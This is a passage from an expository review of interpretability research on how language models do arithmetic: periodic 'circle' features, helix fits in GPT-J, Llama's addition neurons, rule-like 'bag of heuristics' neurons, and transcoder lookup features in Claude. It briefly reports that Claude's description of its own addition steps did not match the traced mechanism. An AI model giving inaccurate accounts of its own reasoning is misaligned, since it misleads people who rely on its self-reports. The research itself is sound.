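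There is an exact way around this, because SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z. Two neurons with the same up vector, opposite gate vectors and opposite down vectors together compute an exact product, so eight gated neurons could add on one circle without error. The architecture therefore permits this kind of addition, but whether a trained model does anything like it has to be tested, starting with whether the model has usable circles.

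### Circles in the embeddings

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at a model's input. They split the embeddings into waves along the number line and found strong peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL, with similar patterns in other pretrained models. They also trained a small GPT-2 on addition from scratch, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with all five random seeds. This shows that pretrained embeddings help with addition, but they also encode other information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic features.

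*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group, gave a reason to distrust the peaks. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including transformers, recurrent networks, word embeddings from the 2010s and the raw frequencies of number tokens in text. The group also trained linear classifiers to predict a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Classifiers for a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 for remainders modulo 2 and 85 for modulo 10. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a larger peak at period 10 after training on the same text, but classifiers trained on its embeddings did no better than chance.

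If the numbers are grouped by their remainder modulo T and the embeddings in each group are averaged, the total power at period T and its harmonics measures how far apart these averages are. If the power is zero, the averages coincide and no linear classifier can beat chance. But the power does not limit how widely the embeddings scatter around their group's average. In the LSTM, they scattered so much along the relevant directions that the groups overlapped. Fu and colleagues also produced the mismatch deliberately by replacing every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. The transformer trained on this text kept its peaks, but its classifiers did no better than chance.

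They criticise Nanda and colleagues, and their own 2024 paper, for inferring modular structure from such spectra. The criticism seems right about the spectra, but it doesn't refute those papers, since both also removed particular frequencies from working models and measured how much performance dropped. Some of the newer results also support the periodic account. In pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear classifiers recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, so usable circles occur in more than one model.

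A network can learn to add without developing circles, so adding well doesn't show that a language model uses them. Fu and colleagues trained transformers directly on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which their tokenizer splits into blocks of three. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carried 1, so the task itself contains modular addition, and the models reliably developed circles. When every number fitted into a single token, the representation depended on the optimizer and the random seed, and the classifiers stayed near chance. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, and it reached 94% accuracy with no visible periodic features and many off-by-one errors.

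### Whether the model uses the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, directly tested whether models use periodic features to add. They ran three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its plain feedforward layers are easier to study.

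They model the residual stream at the token for a as a linear function of nine quantities:

h_a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

They fit the matrix C by regression. They call the whole shape a generalized helix because a circle combined with a steadily increasing coordinate makes a helix.

To find out whether the model relies on this shape, they used a variant of activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the fitted helix point for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. For comparison they patched in the model's full activation for a, a fit with the circles alone, a polynomial in a, and the activation's projection onto the nine directions in which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA). They repeated this for five other tasks. The scores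 below are for the best layer:

| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

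For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation and outperforms PCA, even though PCA can follow whatever shape the data have. Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the formula was flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still outperformed PCA on the remaining 20%.

PCA outperforms the helix on three of the tasks, and a polynomial does exactly as well as the helix on division by 5. The activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this and limit their strong claim to addition.

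They also suggest why a model would use circles instead of putting numbers on a line and adding lengths. GPT-J has an approximate number line, with an R² of 0.997, but it isn't accurate enough for addition. Adding positions on it gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while the model itself gets more than 80% right.

### Which layers build the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b described GPT-J's activations well at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. At some layers, the helix's nine quantities worked better than 27 directions from PCA. They propose that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to this position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the logit of the answer. They consider this a version of the Clock algorithm.

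Two measurements support the division at layer 19. From layer 14 to layer 18, points on the a + b helix became increasingly good substitutes for the feedforward layers' outputs, and most of the effect of those outputs passed through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit worsened and more of the effect reached the logits directly. Attention seems to do little of the adding. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for 84% of attention's total effect, and only four of those had the right inputs and outputs to help build the sum.

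Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined individual neurons. When they fixed all but 4,587 of them, about 1% of the model's total, at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80% of the sums. For each of the 4,587 neurons, they approximated the input to its nonlinearity with a formula made of linear and cosine terms in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance. The terms in a and b were larger in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in a + b were larger from layer 19 onward.

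This is good evidence about what the neurons receive, but the input to a neuron's nonlinearity is only a linear readout of the residual stream, so periodic inputs are expected if the residual stream contains circles. The fits don't cover the next step, in which cosines of a and b would become cosines of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity for the cosine of a sum, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate that computation. Yip and colleagues had already criticized work on small transformers for leaving this step unexplained, and more is left unexplained here. GPT-J has no gates, so it can't multiply two readouts in one neuron and would need an indirect method, perhaps like the angle doubling in the small ReLU models.

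Llama, the only one of the three models with gated layers, fits the account less well. Patching in the a + b helix had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the gated layers may have led it to use additional algorithms.

The models' mistakes offer some indirect support. GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. We would expect this if short-period circles determine the last digit reliably and longer-period circles are less precise. A failure to carry would also give answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that those errors were no more common when the last digits add up to more than 10. Separately, Zhou and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5's errors and most of PaLM-2's were multiples of 10. However, any method that handles the last digit separately could produce errors like these.

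### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied Llama, where the earlier evidence was weakest, and added questions about months, weekdays and hours. When Llama processes the word "August", it represents the month on a circle of twelve. But they argue that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating that circle halfway around.

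Llama's errors count against rotation. If the model rotated around a circle of months, passing December would be no harder than passing any other month. But Llama is right on every month question whose numerical sum is 12 or less, and on only 55% of those with larger sums.

To locate the computation, they used DAS to search for subspaces at the last position that carry the starting month (or weekday, hour or first number), the offset and the result. The scores give the share of swaps that changed the answer as predicted:

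| Task | Start, before feedforward layer 18 | Offset, before the layer | Result, after the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After layer 18, the score for the starting month drops by about 80 points. So for the calendar and clock questions, two separate inputs enter the layer and a combined result leaves it. But in plain addition, the two inputs are already hard to separate before the layer, and Feucht and colleagues describe them as more "fused". Earlier layers may have begun to combine them, so layer 18 explains addition less completely than it explains the other tasks.

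Patching between tasks gives the best evidence that the intermediate result is an ordinary number. Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the result subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months and expected February. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such patches gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. They also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and expected 14. Patches from month questions gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting cases where the model answered exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. September can come from a sum of 9 or 21, and the patched model distinguished the two, which it couldn't have done if layer 18 had stored only a position on a circle of twelve. Even when Llama had answered a month question wrongly,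 the patch produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The weekday results are less tidy. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave numbers that were 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. When the researchers later set the sum by hand, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. They admit this is messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. The two numberings are closer than they look, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, which has the same position as 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the only ones they adjusted for weekdays.

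### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues searched for the neurons responsible by looking for those in layer 18 whose down vectors lie mostly within the result subspace for addition. They set the threshold by eye, and 28 neurons met it. The same test for months, weekdays and hours picked out only one neuron that was not among these 28.

Each of the 28 rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Its down vector also points most strongly into the plane that a linear probe had found for the same period. The agreement is informative because one measurement comes from the neuron's activity and the other from its weights. The ablation results for addition, given earlier, extend to the other tasks (here with offsets of up to one full cycle):

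| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |

Reversing the neurons' signs does more harm than removing the neurons, as the periodic account predicts. On a circle of period 10, a reversed contribution points to 9 when the right digit is 4, so the layer promotes a wrong answer. The column for keeping only the 28 neurons can look like stronger evidence than it is, because the model's other 31 layers stay intact throughout.

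Feucht and colleagues distinguish two ways that neurons combine the two numbers. In a *split* neuron, the gate vector reads one input and the up vector reads the other, as in the calculation at the start of this section. For example, one neuron of period 5 has a gate that responds when the hour is a multiple of five and an up vector that responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large when the sum is also one more than a multiple of five. In a *mixed* neuron, both vectors read both inputs.

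They count 17 of the 28 neurons as split on the hours task, and suggest that splitting helps the model exploit the multiplication in its gates. Their test is looser than that description, because it requires the gate and up vectors each to favour one input by at least 50% but doesn't require them to favour different inputs. All 28 neurons are mixed on plain addition, so the simplest version of the multiplication explanation applies to clock times but not to prompts like "6+8=".

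Mixed neurons could still add angles. If a neuron's gate and up projections both compute cos α + cos β, their product is the square of that sum, which contains a cos α cos β term, as in Gromov's network. This mechanism is possible, but the activation patterns alone don't confirm it.

In each group, the neurons' down vectors, once scaled, together add up to an arrow that points to the sum on the group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point to the positions of 22, while the neurons of periods 50 and 100 barely contribute. Feucht and colleagues show this in plots of particular prompts, where the arrows are sometimes only roughly right. They give no figure comparable to the error that Yip and colleagues measured for their integral on every input.

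The circle of period 2 has two neurons. One fires when an even number is added to an odd one, and the other fires when two even numbers are added. They write in opposite directions. Zeroing both moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity, so the pair seems to help separate answers that the longer-period circles don't distinguish clearly. A true product would treat odd plus odd like even plus even, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. Neither neuron is described as firing for two odd numbers, though the first neuron's inactivity may be enough to leave an even answer ahead. The two neurons could as easily be rules about parity as parts of a trigonometric formula.

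The evidence for the circles as a whole also has weaknesses. To test their causal role in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues used probes trained only on addition to move the activations in month, weekday and hour questions to the angles of a chosen sum. On average, the answers changed accordingly. It is impressive that probes from one task can control three others, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts. The intervention worked well for most target sums on "Seven months after January" but hardly at all on "Three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the features may not fully override what later layers compute, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The intervention shows that these directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that circles of normal size do so.

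The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete too. When only those neurons remain in the layer, most of the new errors occur where both numbers are large, and Feucht and colleagues infer that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model and warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism. They leave the question of how Llama turns 14 into February for later work.

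### Attention or feedforward layers

The earliest of these studies assigned the work differently. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers, to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They then filtered waves of certain frequencies out of what the layers contribute to the logits. Low frequencies correspond to long periods and give the rough size of the answer, while high frequencies give remainders such as odd or even. Accuracy after filtering was as follows:

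| Filtered layers | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feedforward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

They concluded that feedforward layers mainly approximate the sum's magnitude and attention layers mainly do the modular addition. But the later studies found that feedforward layers in GPT-J and Llama build the sum at every period, including the short ones.

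The two accounts conflict only over periods 2, 5 and 10. The filter separates low from high frequencies at a period of about 10, so both accounts would count Llama's neurons of period 20, 50 and 100 as approximating the magnitude. Removing high frequencies from attention alone leaves 78% accuracy, but removing them from the feedforward layers as well leaves 27% (last row of the table). The feedforward layers must therefore supply a good deal of periodic information that attention can usually replace.

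The filter also acts only on the part of a layer's output that directly affects the logits. If a feedforward layer computed the last digit in a form that only later layers can use, and an attention layer then passed it to the output, the filtering results would make attention appear to do the computation. Something like this happens in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found late attention heads that write the helix of a + b to the logits and take it mainly from earlier feedforward layers. This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but it applies a finding from GPT-J to GPT-2-XL, and a model fine-tuned only on addition may divide the work differently.

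## The case that layers are lookup tables or collections of rules

Llama's two parity neurons would be simple rules under an older account of feedforward layers. In that account, each neuron responds to a pattern in the input and raises the scores of outputs that tend to go with it. A layer contains thousands of these associations and adds up the ones that apply.

If each association covers a single input and supplies its answer, the layer is a lookup table, and the only full description is a list of its entries. A rule covers many inputs but only narrows down the answer. For example, the rule "if both numbers are odd, the answer is even" applies to a quarter of all sums and leaves half of the possible answers open, so a model that relies on rules needs to apply several at once.

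### Keys, values and knowledge

The account goes back to Geva and colleagues, who called a neuron's reading vector a key and its writing vector a value. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 neurons at random, ten per layer, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 responded to text ending partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Neurons in the lower nine layers mostly matched wording, while those in higher layers more often matched a topic.

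The evidence about values is thinner. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's writing vector into scores for all tokens and compared the top-scoring token with the one that actually followed the neuron's most activating passage. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, which may write in a format that this conversion can't decode. In higher layers, the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but most neurons remained unexplained. In at least 68% of cases, the whole layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any of its neurons. The exceptions often involved very common words or very short passages, which individual neurons may store outright. So even in the founding study, layers mostly blended many weak associations.

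Other researchers soon made a bolder claim, that feedforward neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could trace a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" to between two and five "knowledge neurons". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to English grammar in BERT, an older language model, and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. The neuron's effect seemed to depend on which words occur together. Removing such neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

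Niu and colleagues also examined a method that edits facts by changing feedforward weights. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence about Ottawa by calling it Canada's capital. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache but left it recommending a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers store "token expression patterns", and that calling these patterns knowledge is at best an oversimplification.

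That is a good argument against the word "knowledge", but a weak one against the idea of a lookup table. A table with an entry under "Canada" returns nothing for a search under "Ottawa", and one that matches wording treats "toothache" and "tooth pain" as different entries. Edits to such a table would fail in roughly the same way. The other side has offered no real rebuttal. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) records the objection and describes how later work widened knowledge neurons into "knowledge circuits" that include attention. Widening them this way accepts much of the objection. The key-value description remains in use despite the dispute, including in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

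Arithmetic is a better test of the idea than facts about the world, because a researcher can list every input a rule should cover and check whether the neuron fires on each one.

### Neurons as arithmetic rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran such a test on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts have the form "226 − 68 =" and cover all four basic operations. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly and numbers that it encodes as a single token, which in Llama means numbers up to 1,000.

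They first located the parts of the model that affect its answer. For each attention head and feedforward layer, they patched in its output from a different random prompt and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied information from one of the numbers or the operator to the last position. Most feedforward layers had an effect, and from the middle of the model onwards this effect was at the last position. Linear probes could read the answer at that position from layer 16 of 32 onwards. This is close to layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues later found the sum in a sibling model.

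To check that they had found enough of the model, they replaced everything outside this set of components (the circuit) with its average output and computed the faithfulness

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_model − N_none)

N is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit of any answer. N_circuit is its value with only the circuit intact, N_none its value with every component replaced by its average, and N_model its value in the unmodified model, which is 1 on these prompts. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. However, N can be close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. If the largest logit is 20 and the right answer has 19.5, N is 0.975, but the model gives a wrong answer. An F of 0.96 therefore does not show that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, as Nikankin and colleagues say it does.

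Next they patched individual neurons. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of a layer, was enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons per operation, few enough to inspect. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter for no other operation.

Many of these neurons have activation patterns that a person can describe. One neuron in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its writing vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It therefore contributes to the answer in the example, 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to just one of the two numbers, for instance when it is even or falls within some range. These neurons often write information that later layers use, rather than directly raising the logits of answers.

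A made-up example shows how rules like these could single out one answer. Suppose that three neurons fire on "226 − 68 =". One raises the scores of all numbers from 150 to 180, another all numbers from 130 to 165, and the third all numbers that end in 8. Each neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158 gets a boost from all three. If the boosts are equal, 158 ends up with the highest score, ahead of numbers such as 168 and 155 that get two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the rules are independent and their order doesn't matter.

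To count the rules, they first drew up a list of types by looking at activation patterns, and then automated the matching:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. Multiply it by the score that the neuron's writing vector gives to the correct answer for that pair.
3. Take the pairs with the largest products.
4. Compare these with the pairs that a rule should cover, and assign the neuron to the rule if the overlap exceeds 0.6.

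The second step matters less for neurons that respond to only one number, since they often don't write answers. The procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. That share is high, but a neuron with an overlap of 0.6 can still deviate from its rule quite often, and a long enough list of candidate rules will match many patterns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule types reflect what people find easy to recognise.

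### Removing rules

Classification alone doesn't show that the model uses the rules, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they zeroed all the neurons assigned to one rule, such as "the first number is even", and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on the covered prompts and by less on the others. They explain that the damage is partial because other rules still support the right answer and because neurons don't always fire when their rule applies.

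The second experiment is more convincing. For each prompt, they used the numbers and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply, then zeroed the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy dropped much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons belonging to rules that didn't apply. The rules therefore predict which neurons a given sum depends on, without any measurement of the model on that sum.

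The account is less successful at explaining mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the mistakes don't seem to come from having too few rules that cover a prompt. The wrong ones did have less total support for the correct answer, measured by adding up each neuron's activation times its score for that answer, but the difference was so slight that it would be hard to use it to predict which sums Llama will get wrong.

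Finally, Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replace some other method that the model learns first. They examined copies of Pythia that its developers had saved during training and published, from step 23,000, the first copy that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. In the earlier copies, neurons that would remain in the final set already supplied 79% of the rules' total contribution on average. Zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy.

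Kantamneni and Tegmark used helices to explain two of these models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a third that is closely related to the smaller Llama. Nikankin and colleagues don't deny that periodic features exist, but regard them as part of a larger mechanism.

### 36 + 59 in Claude

Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time and did not establish how one rule feeds into the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in 2024. They replaced its feedforward layers with a transcoder, a wider substitute trained to reproduce the layers' outputs using units that are rarely active and easier to interpret. Its 30 million units are called features. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features activated which others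 on the way to the answer.

For "36+59=" the graph has two main paths. On the first, a feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the middle feature of each path a lookup table feature, and compare the one for last digits to the addition table that people memorise at school.

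The last digit corrects the rough estimate as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Here the estimate is 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's most common mistake was to be 10 too low.

Splitting the problem greatly reduces storage. A complete table of sums for two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits has 100. The rough path also needs a table, and a small calculation (not from the paper) shows how coarse it can be. Sorting the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five and replacing each number with the middle of its group changes each number by at most 2. The estimated sum is then off by at most 4, which is just accurate enough. For 36 + 59, 36 becomes 37 and 59 becomes 57, so the estimate is 94. This table has 20 × 20 = 400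 entries, so the two tables have 500 in total, compared with 10,000 for the complete table. Groups of ten would be too coarse, since each number could be off by 4.5 and the sum by 9.

For numbers up to 999, the full table would grow to a million entries and the rough one to 40,000, while the table of last digits would still have 100. Instead of storing the rough table, a model could estimate the size of a sum by adding positions on an approximate number line. The table of last digits is the best example for the lookup interpretation, although researchers disagree about whether it differs from a periodic function.

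When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for the answer contained the same two paths as before, so a model's own explanation is evidently an unreliable account of how it adds.

### Sums that nobody wrote down

The table of last digits is not limited to prompts such as "36+59=". Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active in ordinary text that doesn't ask for a sum. In one table of astronomical observations, a measurement began at minute 6. Earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted that this one would end at minute 45, which is 6 + 39.

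Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active when Claude correctly predicts this year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows, and combined with these, the sum leads to 27 instead.

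These cases suggest that each entry works across different contexts but covers only a narrow set of inputs. The feature for 6 and 9 works in journal citations and in tables of measurements, but it handles only that pair of digits. This is more organised than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies, and hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude memorised individual sums as they appeared in its training text.

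Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The graphs also describe the transcoder, which only approximates Claude, so interventions on Claude itself, such as the swap that produced 1998, are stronger evidence than the graphs. Training also pushes a transcoder to use few features at a time, so it may split a smooth computation into narrow pieces that only look like table entries.

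### Greater-than in GPT-2

One behaviour of GPT-2 Small lets us compare a transcoder with the original neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found feedforward neurons that together lower the scores of years before the start year and raise those of later years. The neurons' effects change with the start year in an orderly way, so "greater than" looks like a fair summary of what they do.

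Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the analysis with a transcoder of about 590,000 features. The researchers chose influential features from the graph for this one prompt, and then varied the start year to see what each feature promoted:

| Start years for which the feature has an effect | What it promotes |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly all | Large numbers, especially above 60 |
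| 6 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Numbers around 11 |
| Below 27 | Small numbers, which is usually wrong |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

The first feature favours 62 even when the war began in 1790, so it encodes a preference for large numbers, not a comparison with the start year. The features for 6 to 14 and for 11 alone are so narrow that Goodfire likens them to "special-case lookups". The feature for odd years is unrelated to the task. It is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests it represents opposites in general.

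On the same task, an analysis of neurons finds something close to a comparison, while an analysis of transcoder features finds a mixture of broad preferences and special cases. Some of the difference may come from how Goodfire selected features. With a single prompt about 1711, features that specialise in numbers near 11 are bound to rank highly, and averaging over many start years might have favoured broader ones. The narrowest feature also looks less narrow in ordinary text, where it is active before many different numbers below 30, and Goodfire can't explain this discrepancy. Still, the comparison gives some reason to worry that "lookup table" partly describes the tool rather than the layer.

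### Athletes and their sports

The word "table" fits facts about people, because no formula gives Michael Jordan's sport from the words "Michael" and "Jordan". A model that knows the answer must have stored it. In a 2023 project, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out how a pretrained language model stores such facts. The researchers isolated five consecutive feedforward layers that receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. The layers turn this sum into a representation of one of three sports, and do so correctly for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

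The simplest possibility was that individual neurons detect full names. If one input is 1 when the first name is Michael, another is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0, the neuron ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) fires only when both names are present. Each neuron would detect several athletes, so the model would need fewer neurons. This hypothesis predicts that the five layers work in parallel, that the same neurons support every fact about a person, and that each neuron combines the two names by itself.

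All three predictions failed. Accuracy dropped when the team blocked the connections between the layers, so later layers depend on earlier ones. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Jordan were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another, across nine facts. To test the last prediction, the team measured how much a neuron responds to a full name beyond what the two parts contribute separately:

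E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

E is the average activation. The quantity is 0 if the neuron adds up its responses to the two parts, and 1 if it fires only for the full name. In the neurons that most directly affect the answer, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically produced only about 23% of the response beyond that sum, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

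The second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which later layers look up. The scrambling makes sense because a "basketball neuron" can't work directly from the parts of names. Suppose a plain neuron adds a score for the first name to a score for the surname, and fires if the total is positive. If it fires for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because both pairs of names use the same four scores, so their totals add up to the same positive number.

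The same argument applies to last digits. A plain neuron that fires for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, which both end in 5, must also fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. An earlier step has to combine the digits before a plain neuron can fire for all sums ending in 5 and no others. Claude's features for particular pairs of digits may be such a step. Gated neurons can avoid the problem because they multiply two totals.

The pure form of the scrambling hypothesis also failed. If the early layers produced arbitrary codes, a probe couldn't read an athlete's sport from those codes. Instead, probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. The team thinks a mixture of scrambling and lookup is plausible but admits it is very hard to falsify.

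The clearest single finding was a neuron that is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Removing it made the model noticeably worse on baseball. However, the neuron is also active on the word "External" in "External Links", which has no obvious connection to sport.

The researchers say they "mostly failed" at their more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering the five layers, which is a reason for caution about claiming that a lookup table is the simple option. Calling these layers a table correctly describes what they compute but explains little about how they compute it. The same was true of the formulas for modular addition before Yip and colleagues looked at the neurons.

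### What should break

If a model relies on stored entries or rules, its errors should cluster where training provided few examples. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 700, so the model needs other neurons for that result, which it may not have learned. By contrast, a model that adds angles should do equally well wherever it places both numbers accurately on its circles.

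The existing experiments don't test this well. Nikankin and colleagues studied only numbers that fit into one token, and within that range a shortage of rules didn't explain the errors. Larger numbers take up several tokens, so a failure on them could come from trouble combining the tokens. A cleaner test would be to train a small model on sums that exclude one combination of last digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A model with a table of last digits should then get the last digit wrong on exactly those sums, while a model that adds angles should get it right, since it can learn the positions of 6 and 9 from the other sums they appear in.

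It should also be possible to remove rules one at a time. The ablations in Llama partly support this, because zeroing one rule's neurons mostly hurt the sums that the rule covers. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 also partly supports it. But removing periodic features can cause selective damage too. For example, zeroing Llama's two parity neurons favoured answers of the wrong parity, which would be expected under both accounts.

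Rules about ranges give a sharper test. The circles researchers have found in these models all have periods that divide 100, so 158 and 258 have the same position on each. If removing the neuron for results between 150 and 180 harms subtractions that give 158 but not those that give 258, circles alone can't explain what the neuron does. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix might explain it, because the helix also has a coordinate that increases steadily with the number.

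## The case that such readings overstate what the layers do

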